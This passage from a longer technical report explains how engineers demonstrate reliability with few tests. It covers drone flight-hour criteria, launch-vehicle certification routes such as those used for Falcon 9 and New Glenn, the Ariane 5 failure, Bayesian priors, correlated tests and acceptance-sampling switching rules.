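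The 7% figure for random failures in the rocket-engine standard by Murphy and colleagues follows from the same arithmetic. The four qualification engines run for ten lifetimes in total, which shows a reliability of about 93% at 50% confidence.

The planner must supply the shape, and a test without failures can't show whether it is right. Suppose engineers assume a shape of 2 and run 15 units for twice the required life without a failure. The test gives 95% confidence if the assumption is correct, but 79% if failures are really random and 66% if early faults dominate. The shape should therefore come from failures of similar hardware. Without such data, engineers can calculate the number of units for each plausible shape and use the largest. The conversion also assumes one dominant failure mode, but a real engine may have both early faults and wear-out.

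Engineers can sometimes test even fewer units by measuring performance instead of only recording passes and failures. For example, they might measure how much force an explosive bolt cutter delivers and compare it with the force needed to cut the bolt. If every unit exceeds the requirement by a wide and consistent margin, a handful of tests may suggest a very low failure rate. Benedict puts the practical minimum at about six devices, compared with about 1,200 for pass/fail tests. But six are enough only if engineers can assume how the measurements vary between units. With so few units, they can't check that assumption at the extremes, where failures happen, and Benedict warns that extrapolating that far may be grossly misleading.

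### Failure-free flight time for small drones

For equipment in continuous use, planners can count hours instead of tests. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is exp(−λT). Showing with confidence C that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes −ln(1 − C)/λ hours without a failure. At 95% confidence, this is about three times the target average time between failures. To show a rate of no more than one failure per 1,000 hours, a programme would need about 3,000 failure-free hours, which three aircraft could share.

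The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses failure-free flight time to approve the design of some small drones. Its *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for Amazon's MK27-2, an 89-pound delivery drone, require flight tests with no failure that prevents the drone from completing its flight or causes it to lose control, leave its permitted area, or make an emergency landing outside the operator's recovery area. When a commenter asked what percentage of such failures would be acceptable, the FAA said none. The criteria do not state how many hours of flight are required.

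Several rules prevent a maker from accumulating hours through easy flights alone. Once a drone starts the test programme, the maker must report all its flights. The flights must cover the full range of speed, weight, wind, temperature and other conditions, including the worst combinations. They must not require exceptional piloting skill, and technicians may do only the maintenance that the manual prescribes. ASTM's industry standard, *Standard Practice for Development of a Durability and Reliability Flight Demonstration Program* (2020), also requires the maker to use at least three aircraft and keep their configuration fixed throughout. It calls for a record of every anomaly, including those that do not count as failures.

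The amount of testing depends on where the drone will operate. The FAA requires fewer hours for a drone that will spray or survey farmland than for the same drone delivering packages in a city, because a crash in the city is more likely to hit someone. The maker describes the intended operation in detail, and operators may fly the drone only within the conditions the maker tested.

The FAA first proposed to base the testing on population density and to bar drones from flying over areas denser than the tests had covered. It dropped the idea because population density measures where people live, not where they are when a drone passes overhead. A drone in a dense city may follow a strip of parkland with few people beneath it, while another may cross an industrial district that has almost no residents but is crowded during working hours. The drone's height and speed also affect the risk. The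 FAA made the same change for other applicants, including the maker of the Wingcopter 198, whose criteria appeared in the Federal Register in March 2022.

Setting the required hours by "reliability category" instead of population density fits the risk better but makes planning harder. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), a study by US universities for the FAA, followed several drone makers that had difficulty drawing up budgets and test plans after the FAA made this change. The whole process was originally estimated to take 90 days, but after two and a half years only a few companies had reached the critical flight-test stage. ASSURE attributes the delays to many causes, including slow document reviews and applicants new to aviation, so the required hours were only part of the problem.

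A drone industry group also asked to reduce the hours by getting credit for finding and fixing the cause of a failure, and another commenter wanted credit for a reliability analysis. The FAA replied that it did not expect analysis to be part of this demonstration. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) for Wing's Hummingbird, a 15-pound delivery drone, allows the agency to reset the flight hours to zero after a failure, depending on how much redesign the failure requires.

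Relying on flight time is practical here because the drones pose limited risk. Under the ASTM standard, an eligible drone flies no higher than 400 feet, stays away from open-air crowds and has no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. European regulators suggested that the FAA also require a structured development process for critical software. The FAA declined, reasoning that successful tests of the whole aircraft would give enough confidence for a low-risk design.

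The FAA may soon rely less on this case-by-case method. Its proposed Part 108 rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight would instead accept designs under industry standards, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final rule is due by 7 December 2026 and has been under regulatory review since July.

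### Failure rates too low to test

Flight time can support a claim of one failure in thousands of hours. For the computers that control an airliner or a nuclear reactor, the target may be closer to one in a billion hours. By the same formula, showing that rate at 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the test time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would fail on average once in ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

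Even a test that ran until the first failure would be a poor one, because the failure rate can't be estimated well from a single failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that the test must continue to the third failure to distinguish this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% risk of rejecting the good system and a 1% risk of accepting the bad one. With 10,000 units, that takes 342 years on average.

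Faster testing helps only some systems. If software receives one input a day and each test input takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. But flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so tests that take a tenth of a second per input run no faster than real use. Running a million simulated copies at once would cut the time to about 14 months, but testers would need a simulator that produces rare and dangerous situations as often as real flight does, and a way to check every output. An error in the simulator would affect every copy.

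One proposed shortcut is a reliability-growth model. Programmers test the software until it fails, fix the fault and test again. As they remove faults, failures become rarer, and the model extends that trend to predict the reliability of the latest version. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% at the first recorded stage to less than 0.1% at the sixth. The fitted trend predicted that the software would meet the target after programmers removed 23 faults.

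But they would have to find those faults first, and the last ones would almost never cause a failure. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the six programs in the experiment, the projected time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend seen in a handful of common faults also holds for faults billions of times rarer, which no practical test could check.

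Another proposal is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and have the computer use the majority result. If each version fails once in a million runs, a rate engineers could confirm by testing, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would have about a one-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour, which is far lower than any test could show.

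This works for random hardware faults, because engineers can give each computer its own power supply and casing. But separate teams of programmers may misread the same requirement or mishandle the same difficult case. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases each. Several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, the three-version system above could have up to about a 1% chance of failing in an hour.

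Testing can't show whether a particular set of versions is independent enough. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A team could test the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If the team assumed independence, it would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. To show that joint failures are rare enough to meet the requirement, it would have to measure them directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

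Butler and Finelli argue that neither redundant software nor fixing faults makes it possible to demonstrate a failure rate near one in a billion hours by experiment, though redundant software may still be safer than a single version and fixing faults certainly improves a program. They see two alternatives, and find neither appealing. One is to accept a target that tests can reach, and the other is to stop relying on tests to prove the failure rate.

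## Replacing flights with engineering review and earlier experience

Showing 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes 45 consecutive successful flights, and few launch customers can wait that long. US government agencies therefore accept a shorter flight record if the launch company lets their engineers examine the rocket's design, manufacture and testing. Agencies also give credit for heritage, meaning evidence from earlier use of the same or a similar design. Engineering review or heritage evidence can replace a flight only if it would reveal the same faults as the flight.

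### NASA's six routes to certification

NASA's launch risk policy, NPD 8610.7D, covers uncrewed payloads and sorts rockets into high, medium and low risk. A high-risk rocket needs no flight record. NASA offers three ways to reach each of the other two levels, and does more of its own engineering work when a rocket has a shorter flight record.

The policy dates from January 2008 and is still in force. NASA revalidated it with a third change on 15 May 2023, and the agency's list of directives says it expires on 15 May 2028. *2026 Astrophysics Small Explorer (SMEX) Announcement of Opportunity Program Library Change Log* (2026) lists newer versions of several other policies up to June 2026, but none of this one. The requirements below are those of the 2012 amendment.

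| Risk level | Successful flights | NASA's added engineering work |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 in a row | Little: no audits and no design certification review |
| Low | 6, at least 3 in a row | Audits, a design certification review, independent checks of the company's analyses |
| Low | 3, at least 2 in a row | Audits, acceptance-test results, review boards for each subsystem, independent checks of analyses, a diagram of possible failure causes for the whole vehicle |
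| Medium | 6 in a row | Little: no audits and no design certification review |
| Medium | 3, at least 2 in a row | Audits, a design certification review, independent checks of analyses |
| Medium | 1 | Audits, acceptance-test results, review boards for each subsystem, an independent check of the loads between rocket and payload |

Under every alternative, the rocket must carry instruments, and NASA assesses the reliability of its design. Every flight that counts must also meet the same conditions on predicted limits and anomalies.

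Several of the shorter routes allow some failures. A rocket with six successes in eight flights could meet the flight requirement for low-risk status if three of the successes were consecutive. That record demonstrates only about 68% reliability at 50% confidence, compared with 95% for 14 straight successes. The engineering work therefore has to compensate for any failures as well as for the smaller number of flights.

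NASA acknowledges that its reliability figures hold at only 50% confidence. It says that the calculation uses only the success or failure of each flight, and that its other checks make the true confidence "appreciably higher" under every alternative, though it does not quantify the gain. The reasoning is sound, because a rocket that flies close to its predicted loads gives more reassurance than one that barely survives, but both count equally as successes in the success-run formula.

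### What the reviews can find

NASA's audits cover manufacturing, operations, systems engineering and quality control. An auditor might discover that technicians are skipping an inspection, or that a supplier has changed an alloy without telling anyone. Six successful flights would not reveal the change if it affects only rockets still in the factory. Guarro found that most launch failures come from process and design errors, which is a good reason to audit processes and designs.

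The design certification review covers the test programme, the qualification of hardware and software, and the launch site. Reviewers can check whether engineers qualified each part for the conditions it will face. For example, they could find that a valve was tested only down to −20°C, although a long coast in space can chill it to −60°C. Short missions would not reveal that design error, however many were flown.

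Independent verification and validation means NASA checks the company's analyses for itself. It can build its own model, evaluate the company's model or review the company's results, depending on the rocket's complexity and heritage. These checks are suited to finding faults that appear only in rare conditions, such as steering that becomes unstable in an unusually strong wind. Building a separate model gives the best protection, because an engineer who only reviews the company's results may not notice that an input was wrong.

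When a rocket is considered for medium-risk status after one flight, NASA limits the independent check to the coupled loads analysis, which calculates how the rocket and its payload shake each other. An earlier flight may reveal little about this vibration, because a heavier or more flexible payload changes it.

For vehicles with the shortest flight records, specialists on engineering review boards also examine the vehicle one subsystem at a time. NASA looks at comprehensive acceptance-test results too, which can reveal a pump that passed its test but drew more current than every other pump of its type. The higher current may point to a manufacturing fault or early wear.

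For low-risk status after three flights, NASA adds a "fishbone" diagram of the full vehicle, which traces a failure back to its possible causes. The diagram can reveal faults that cross from one subsystem to another, such as a leak in one that freezes a pipe in the other, which separate review boards could each miss.

All these methods depend on someone asking the right question. A reviewer could have predicted the leftover thrust that destroyed the third Falcon 1, but only by asking how the engine would shut down in a vacuum. The flight revealed the problem even though nobody had thought to look for it.

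### The Space Force's two-flight option

In 2011 the US Air Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, agreed on a *Coordinated Strategy for New Entrant Launch Vehicle Certification*. It adopted NASA's alternatives for reaching low-risk status and added a fourth, which requires just two consecutive successes.

In exchange, the government must accept the results of the company's design reviews, from the first statement of requirements to the detailed design. It also audits the finished vehicle to see whether it performs as specified and matches its drawings. These reviews and audits can expose a requirement that the designers misunderstood at the start and that two successful flights might not test.

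The Space Force now runs this process for national security launches through its buying arm, Space Systems Command. A company can choose two, three, six or 14 flights, and the command examines the design and qualification tests more closely when the company chooses fewer. The command describes certification flights as a small part of the whole process.

### Falcon 9 and the three-flight route

SpaceX chose three flights for certifying version 1.1 of its Falcon 9. It completed them between September 2013 and January 2014, but the Air Force did not certify the rocket until 26 May 2015. The Air Force put 150 people and more than $60 million into the review, which took much longer than the flights and included 21 major subsystem reviews and 700 audits.

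That sum was about the list price of one Falcon 9 launch, which was reasonable for a buyer whose satellites, as SpaceNews notes, typically cost more than the rockets that carry them. But in 2015 a panel led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, criticised the Air Force for pushing SpaceX towards traditional government methods. Reviewers who demand changes because a design is unfamiliar can add cost and delay without making the rocket safer.

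SpaceX kept launching for other customers during the review, and Falcon 9 version 1.1 had flown 13 times without losing a mission when the Air Force certified it. The rocket broke up on its 14th flight a month later, on 28 June 2015, which would have left it one success short under the 14-flight alternative.

SpaceX traced the failure to a strut that broke in the second stage at about a fifth of its rated load. NASA investigators considered a design error a credible cause because SpaceX had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without adequate screening or testing. Neither the Air Force's long review nor 13 successful flights exposed the problem in time, although a review of qualification evidence should be good at finding such an error. One failure does not show that the three-flight route was a mistake, and later versions of Falcon 9 have flown hundreds of times with very few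 losses.

### New Glenn's four-flight plan

In 2022, the Space Force approved the certification plan for New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket. Blue Origin counts the first launch, in January 2025, as the first certification flight. The second succeeded that November. In December, the head of Space Systems Command confirmed that the company had chosen a four-flight path, with a substantial data review after the last flight, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin halfway through 4-flight certification*.

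The published options do not include four flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Glenn Rocket Aces Launch and Landing* reported that the Space Force would not discuss the plan because it was proprietary. The two sides most likely adapted a standard option, since the 2011 strategy lets each agency tailor the requirements. They may, for instance, have taken the three-flight option and replaced some of the review with a fourth flight, but neither side has confirmed this.

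New Glenn's third flight lifted off on 19 April 2026. The upper stage completed its first burn, but one of its engines did not reach full thrust during the second, about 69 minutes after liftoff according to Aviation Week. The rocket left a communications satellite in an orbit too low for it to operate. According to Engadget's *Blue Origin cleared to launch New Glenn rocket again after FAA investigation*, the FAA identified the direct cause as a leak of very cold fluid that froze a hydraulic line. Blue Origin took nine corrective actions, and the FAA cleared the rocket to fly again in May.

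Later that month, another New Glenn exploded on its pad during an engine firing before the fourth flight. Central Florida Public Media's *Engine valve to blame for Blue Origin rocket explosion* (2026) reports that the blast destroyed the rocket and badly damaged the launch site. In *GS1-3 Hotfire Updates* (2026), Blue Origin traced the explosion to the main oxygen valve on one of the seven first-stage engines. It planned to fit a modified valve to existing engines, and in August it was still examining other possible causes. The three earlier launches used seven first-stage engines each, and those 21 engine runs in flight had not exposed the fault.

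New Glenn remains uncertified. The Vanguard USA's *ULA sets Nov. 13 Vulcan return to flight with Amazon Leo* (2026) reported in late October that only SpaceX and United Launch Alliance (ULA) had rockets certified for the most sensitive national security missions. TecnoAndroid's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* gives 22 January 2027 as the provisional date for New Glenn's next flight. If the plan requires four successful flights, New Glenn still needs two more.

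Under a two-flight plan, the last required flight would have been in November 2025, before either accident. The Space Force would have reviewed the design more deeply and might have found one or both faults, but it might also have certified New Glenn with both still present.

### Credit for earlier designs

US rules halve the minimum flight-test time for a turbine-powered aircraft if its type of engine has already been used in a certificated aircraft. Before the FAA approves most new aircraft designs, 14 CFR 21.35 requires flight tests to check that the aircraft and its equipment function properly and reliably. These tests must total at least 300 hours if the aircraft has a type of turbine engine that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours otherwise.

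These hours are suited to finding faults in how the engine works with the rest of the aircraft, but they cannot demonstrate the reliability that passengers expect. Even 300 hours without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that failures occur no more than about once in 100 hours. The rule makes sense because engines also go through their own certification tests, and earlier service has already exposed many of an established engine's faults.

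Credit for earlier experience is harder to judge when a new design differs from the old one in several ways. In an earlier version of its launch policy, NASA allowed low-risk status after three or six flights only if the rocket belonged to an evolved family and its maker already had a rocket certified at that level, while a newcomer needed 14 flights. NASA dropped the heritage condition in its 2008 policy, which let new companies qualify with fewer flights but left reviewers with more to establish.

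The current policy still gives some credit for heritage because it defines a configuration only by its main propulsive stages and ignores strap-on boosters. A rocket can therefore add boosters without restarting its flight count. Boosters can still fail, as they did on two flights of ULA's Vulcan, which took the two-flight route.

The first flight of Ariane 5 shows how earlier experience can mislead engineers. The rocket's guidance unit contained an alignment function that was useful only before liftoff. On Ariane 4, engineers had let the function run for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the countdown could restart quickly if it stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the programme kept it because the software had worked well and engineers saw a risk in changing it.

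The function converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Engineers had protected four similar conversions against oversized values, but left this one and two others unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. That was safe on Ariane 4 because its trajectory kept the number well within range, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast.

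About 37 seconds after engine ignition, the number exceeded the limit and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go, which turned the rocket so sharply that it broke up.

Ariane 4's record was good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4's trajectory, but another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have revealed nothing about how it handled Ariane 5's. Before relying on earlier flight experience, a programme should therefore list every difference from the earlier system in design, manufacture, operating conditions (such as Ariane 5's trajectory) and use, then test or analyse each one.

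### How much review equals a flight

No formula converts reviews into flights, so NASA relied on engineering judgement when it chose six flights with one set of reviews, or three with another. The table shows what share of bad rockets the reviews would have to reject for a route with fewer flights to reject them as often as a run of 14 flights would. It assumes that every flight must succeed and that the reviews and flights are independent.

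| Rocket's true reliability | Reviews plus 6 flights | Reviews plus 3 flights | Reviews plus 2 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 43% | 46% |
| 80% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| 70% | 94% | 98% | 99% |

If reviews are to replace 11 of 14 flights, they need to catch fewer than half of the rockets that are only slightly below standard, but almost all of the poor ones. A rocket that fails three times in ten would almost always fail at least once in 14 flights, but would complete three flights without a failure about a third of the time. Reviewers may well find poor rockets easier to spot than marginal ones, but an otherwise careful design can have one serious flaw, and nobody has measured how often reviews catch such flaws.

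Reviewers may also share the designers' assumptions. The Ariane 5 programme held extensive reviews, but its partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the guidance unit's specification, so anyone checking the unit against that specification would have found nothing wrong. The inquiry board concluded that the reviews had not fully analysed the software's limits. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, separately written programs often failed on the same inputs, which suggests that another team may make the same mistakes. Reviewers are more likely to catch such errors if they build their own models and question the requirements before checking that the design meets them.

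Defenders of the shorter routes reply that a few flights provide almost no statistical evidence of reliability. Even 14 successes are far too few to demonstrate 95% reliability at 90% confidence, so they give the owner of a billion-dollar satellite little assurance. These defenders argue that buyers depend on engineering judgement whichever route they choose, and that waiting for 11 more flights mainly delays the mission.

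This is a strong argument for reviewing every rocket, even one with 14 successes, because a long record in mild conditions can hide a design error that careful analysis would find. It is a weaker argument for dropping flights, because a flight can also expose a fault that nobody suspected, as New Glenn's third did, and the success-run formula doesn't count that benefit. Before dropping a planned flight, a programme should list the untested conditions it would have covered and the review or ground test that will cover each one instead. If nothing else can cover a condition, such as stage separation in a vacuum, the programme should keep a flight that does.

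## Deciding whether to cut tests after early success

A programme that decides to replace flights with reviews before testing starts can work out what it is giving up. The decision is harder partway through testing, for example when a programme that planned 14 test flights has flown six without a failure and someone suggests skipping the other eight. Whether to skip them depends on how likely they are to reveal a failure and how serious the same failure would be in service.

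### The chance that the next eight flights would reveal a failure

Unlike the success-run formula, a Bayesian calculation can give that probability. It starts with a prior, which is how likely each possible reliability seemed before the first flight, and updates it after each result.

The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It has the same effect as adding two imagined flights to the record, one success and one failure. Six real successes then bring the count to seven successes in eight flights, so the seventh flight has a 7/8 chance of success. If it succeeds, the count becomes eight in nine, and the next flight has an 8/9 chance. For all eight remaining flights, the chance of success is

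7/8 × 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × 14/15 = 7/15

because each denominator cancels the numerator after it. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 8/15, or 53%.

An engineer with good reason to trust the vehicle might start from a prior worth 38 successes in 40 flights. Six more successes make it 44 in 46, and the same multiplication gives

44/46 × 45/47 × … × 51/53 = (44 × 45)/(52 × 53) = 0.72

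The chance of at least one failure is then 28%. So two people can calculate correctly from the same six flights and get estimates that differ by a factor of almost two.

Even if all eight tests succeeded, the chance of at least one failure in the next eight flights would still be 35% starting from the uniform prior and 25% starting from the 38-in-40 prior. Successful flights change the estimate most for someone who knew little at the start.

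### Weighing the flights against a loss in service

The vehicle's seventh flight will probably take place whatever the programme decides, either as a test or carrying a customer's satellite. Engineers learn much the same either way, so the main advantage of a test is that a failure would not destroy a satellite. The test is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of the satellite.

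Suppose a flight that earns nothing costs the programme $60 million, and the satellite waiting for a launch is worth $1 billion. With the uniform prior, the seventh flight has a 1/8 chance of failure, so launching the satellite on it carries an average loss of $125 million. Even the 14th flight, after 13 successes, has a 1/15 chance of failure and an average loss of $67 million. That is still more than the cost of a test flight, so all eight tests are worth flying. With the 38-in-40 prior, the average loss is $43 million on the seventh flight and $38 million on the 14th, so none of the eight is worth flying.

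With a $300 million satellite, stopping at six would be the better choice even under the uniform prior. A programme can also lower the cost of each test, which may justify more of them, by selling the test flights cheaply to customers who accept the risk. Delay is a reason to run fewer tests, because a satellite that waits for eight more flights may lose years of revenue. The calculation helps little when the vehicle will carry people, since few programmes would assign a monetary value to a crew's lives.

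*Bayesian zero-failure reliability demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) looks for the number of failure-free tests that minimises the combined cost of testing and later failures. *Bayesian reliability demonstration for failure-free periods* (Coolen, Coolen-Schrijner and Rahrouh, 2005) treats the case in which one failure in service ends the whole operation. Starting from a uniform prior, a programme needs 71 successful tests to reach a 90% chance of eight service flights without a failure. Both papers found that the required number of tests is very sensitive to the prior, and they warn against assuming that a supposedly neutral prior is harmless.

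### Where the prior should come from

Engineering models are usually a poor source of reliability estimates for early flights, although most programmes have already used one to calculate a predicted reliability. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that such models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and use have removed many of its early faults. The probability of failure on a first flight can be ten times that of a mature vehicle.

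The record of earlier vehicles is a better guide. Cross and Vesely found 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new or heavily modified American launch vehicles since 1980. They included only makers that already had at least five successful launches.

New makers of launch vehicles have failed much more often on early flights than experienced ones. Worldwide from 1980 to 2002, makers that had never launched successfully had eight failures in 11 early attempts, while experienced makers had five in 18, according to the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). The FAA's draft circular *Probability of Failure Analysis*, opened for comment through *Advisory Circular No. 450.131-1, Probability of Failure* (2025), counts 19 failures in the first 67 flights of new vehicles by new operators. It sorts these flights into three groups by the maker's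 experience and whether the engine was new. One group had ten failures in 14 flights. The other two had similar failure rates, so according to the draft, there is no good reason to separate them.

The 2005 guide accepts a uniform prior once a vehicle has flown twice, so the 53% answer is defensible. For a vehicle with six clean flights, the guide's table gives a failure probability of 0.12 with an upper limit of 0.24, and the uniform prior gives almost the same probability. The FAA may adjust the estimate for factors such as the quality of the maker's engineering, but the result must stay within the table's limits. The figures are meant to protect people on the ground from debris, so some flights count as failures that a satellite's owner would call successes, and vice versa.

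The newer draft favors starting from the records of similar vehicles and updating with the vehicle's own flights, because a table based only on the vehicle's own record leaves out everything known about its maker. It also includes a check on the estimate, under which the operator should reconsider the method if two failures occur fewer than 1/(1.5 × the predicted failure probability) flights apart. For an operator who began with the 38-in-40 prior and now predicts a 4.3% chance of failure, that means two failures within 15 flights.

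Choosing the right record does not settle how much weight to give it. The table shows the effect after six clean flights.

| Prior | Chance that the next flight fails | Chance of a failure in the next eight |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 12.5% | 53% |
| 38 successes in 40 flights | 4.3% | 28% |
| Experienced makers' 151 early flights, at full weight | 9.6% | 54% |
| Cross and Vesely's estimate for a hypothetical new vehicle | 2.1% | 11% |

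Giving the 151 flights full weight means treating them as though this vehicle had flown them all, so six more successes hardly change the estimated failure probability. Cross and Vesely's estimate starts at 13.4% for the first flight because their hypothetical vehicle has more engines than average. It halves after one success and falls to 2.1% after six. A prior worth only about one flight produces the same curve, and extending that curve gives the 11% in the table.

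A light prior makes sense if vehicles differ greatly in risk. A few bad designs then account for most early failures, and six clean flights are good evidence that this vehicle is not one of them. If new vehicles are all about equally risky, six flights add little to the existing record. An engineer who proposes the 38-in-40 prior should therefore say which vehicles made those 40 flights, because flights of an almost identical rocket deserve far more weight than flights of rockets that merely look similar.

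The prior can account for each part's flight history separately. In Cross and Vesely's example, the solid boosters and upper-stage engines have flown before, so each gets credit for five successful flights, while the new first-stage engine, payload fairing, stage separation and software get none. This lowers the estimated probability of failure on the first flight from 13.4% to about 9%. Cross and Vesely caution that new technology may fail in ways that no earlier vehicle has shown.

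A planner should run the calculation with every prior that a reasonable reviewer might defend. If the result supports stopping under all of them, the choice of prior doesn't affect the decision. If it supports stopping only under the most optimistic prior, the case for cutting tests depends on that prior, and its supporters need to defend the prior before anyone takes the six successes into account.

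### Assuming the least favourable prior

Engineers can often justify one claim about a vehicle's failure rate but not a full prior distribution. From its design and ground tests, they might be 70% sure that it fails no more than 2% of the time, but have no basis for dividing the other 30% among higher failure rates. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that filling in the rest of the prior adds unjustified assumptions. When the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the result.

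Conservative Bayesian inference assumes only the statement that engineers can defend. It uses the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the vehicle among all priors consistent with that statement. Confidence here means the assessor's probability that the vehicle meets its requirement, which is different from the confidence level of a test rule.

Suppose the requirement is a failure probability of no more than 10%. If every flight has succeeded, the least favourable prior puts the 70% on a vehicle that fails exactly 2% of the time, the worst that still fits the engineers' statement. It puts the other 30% on a vehicle that fails only just over 10% of the time, because that is the unacceptable vehicle most likely to get through the tests. After n successes, the confidence is

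θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence of 0.7, ε is the 2% failure probability and p is the 10% limit. After six flights, the good vehicle contributes 0.7 × 0.98⁶, or 0.620, and the bad one 0.3 × 0.9⁶, or 0.159. The confidence is 0.620/0.779, or 80%.

| Prior confidence in the 2% figure | Confidence in the 10% limit after 6 successes | After 14 successes |
|---|---|---|
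| 30% | 42% | 59% |
| 70% | 80% | 88% |
| 90% | 94% | 97% |

An assessor who starts with no confidence in the 2% figure will still have none after any number of successful flights, because the vehicle could always be slightly too unreliable to meet it. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved as good as their makers believed. The assessor should then reduce it somewhat in case those records are incomplete.

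### When a clean record adds little

The table assumes that flights are independent. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao drop that assumption in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. They let the assessor assign some probability to positive correlation, which means that one result makes the same result more likely next time. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, so a hundred successes provide no more evidence than one.

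If the assessor with 70% prior confidence allows a 5% chance that the flights are positively correlated, Salako and Zhao's method gives 78% confidence after six successes, compared with 80% without that possibility. After 14 successes, the figures are 84% and 88%. With the possible correlation included, confidence peaks at about 87% near the 30th successful flight, then declines to about two-thirds after 100. It declines because the worst case explains a long clean record better than a reliable vehicle does. A vehicle that fails 2% of the time has a 13% chance of completing 100 flights without a failure, compared with almost 90% for a vehicle just over the 10% limit whose flights all repeat the result of the first.

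A test record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a perfect one, because failures can rule out perfect correlation between the tests. Perfectly correlated tests would all pass or all fail. For example, if a test rig's failure detector might be disconnected, even a thousand passes don't show whether it works. A single recorded failure shows that it does, which makes the passes after it believable.

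In Salako and Zhao's result, a growing clean record undermines confidence only if the assessor allows for positive correlation and can't claim that the system might have no faults. A simple protection system in a nuclear plant might be free of design faults, and in that case clean tests never reduce confidence. However, with 70% confidence that the system is fault-free and a 5% chance of correlation, confidence can't rise above about 93%.

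Prior confidence also has to be high enough for testing to help. If the assessor doubts equally that the design meets its target and that the tests are independent, say by 30% each, every unacceptable system could be one whose tests always agree, so clean results add almost nothing. After isolated failures, confidence can recover only if the assessor was initially more confident that the design meets its target than that the test results are positively correlated. After back-to-back failures, prior confidence in the target must exceed prior confidence in negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely. Even then, each failure greatly increases the number of successes needed afterwards.

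The possibility that test results are correlated has a modest practical effect for a rocket with six or 14 flights, but the effect can be much larger for software that runs thousands of tests. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests, and an assessor who assumes the results are independent can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 20,000 uses. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the results are positively correlated, that claim weakens to less than once in ten uses. The remedy is evidence that the tests could have failed, such as varied test conditions and a check that the instruments would register a fault.

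### Rules for relaxing and restoring tests

If a programme plans 14 flights but stops whenever the first six succeed, its real standard is six flights. It can stop there, but it can then claim only 89% reliability at 50% confidence, rather than the 95% reliability that 14 successes would support at the same confidence.

Factories avoid this problem by agreeing in advance when inspection may become lighter. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a few items from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains few enough defects. Under the international standard, ISO 2859-1, which grew out of the US military's MIL-STD-105, inspectors switch between normal, tightened and reduced inspection according to recent results. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (MIL-STD-105E, Z1.4)* gives the American version of the switching rules.

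| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| From normal to reduced inspection | Inspectors accept ten lots in a row |
| From reduced back to normal | They reject one lot |
| From normal to tightened | They reject two of five consecutive lots |
| From tightened back to normal | They accept five lots in a row |
| Discontinue sampling inspection | Five lots in a row remain on tightened inspection |

Inspection can be relaxed after ten lots in a row are accepted, but a single rejection restores the original level. If each lot has a 95% chance of acceptance, a factory has about a 60% chance of getting ten accepted in a row. If each lot has only a 70% chance, that falls to less than 3%.

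ISO (1999) intends the rules mainly for a continuing series of lots, long enough for switching to work. It lets the responsible authority decide whether to move to reduced inspection, because that move saves money, whereas tightening protects the customer. In April, *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reported that a new edition would add skip-lot inspection, a further step that can save more time and money. The edition's final draft had passed in December 2025, but editing errors were still delaying publication.

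Few rocket programmes build enough vehicles to copy these numbers, and sampling is better at catching a decline in manufacturing than a design error that every unit shares. The structure is still useful. After six clean flights, a programme could move from dedicated tests to flights with inexpensive payloads, keep the full set of sensors and the review after each flight, and return to dedicated tests after one serious anomaly. If it instead cancelled eight flights and removed the sensors, only a failure in service would lead it to resume testing.

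### Sampling after release

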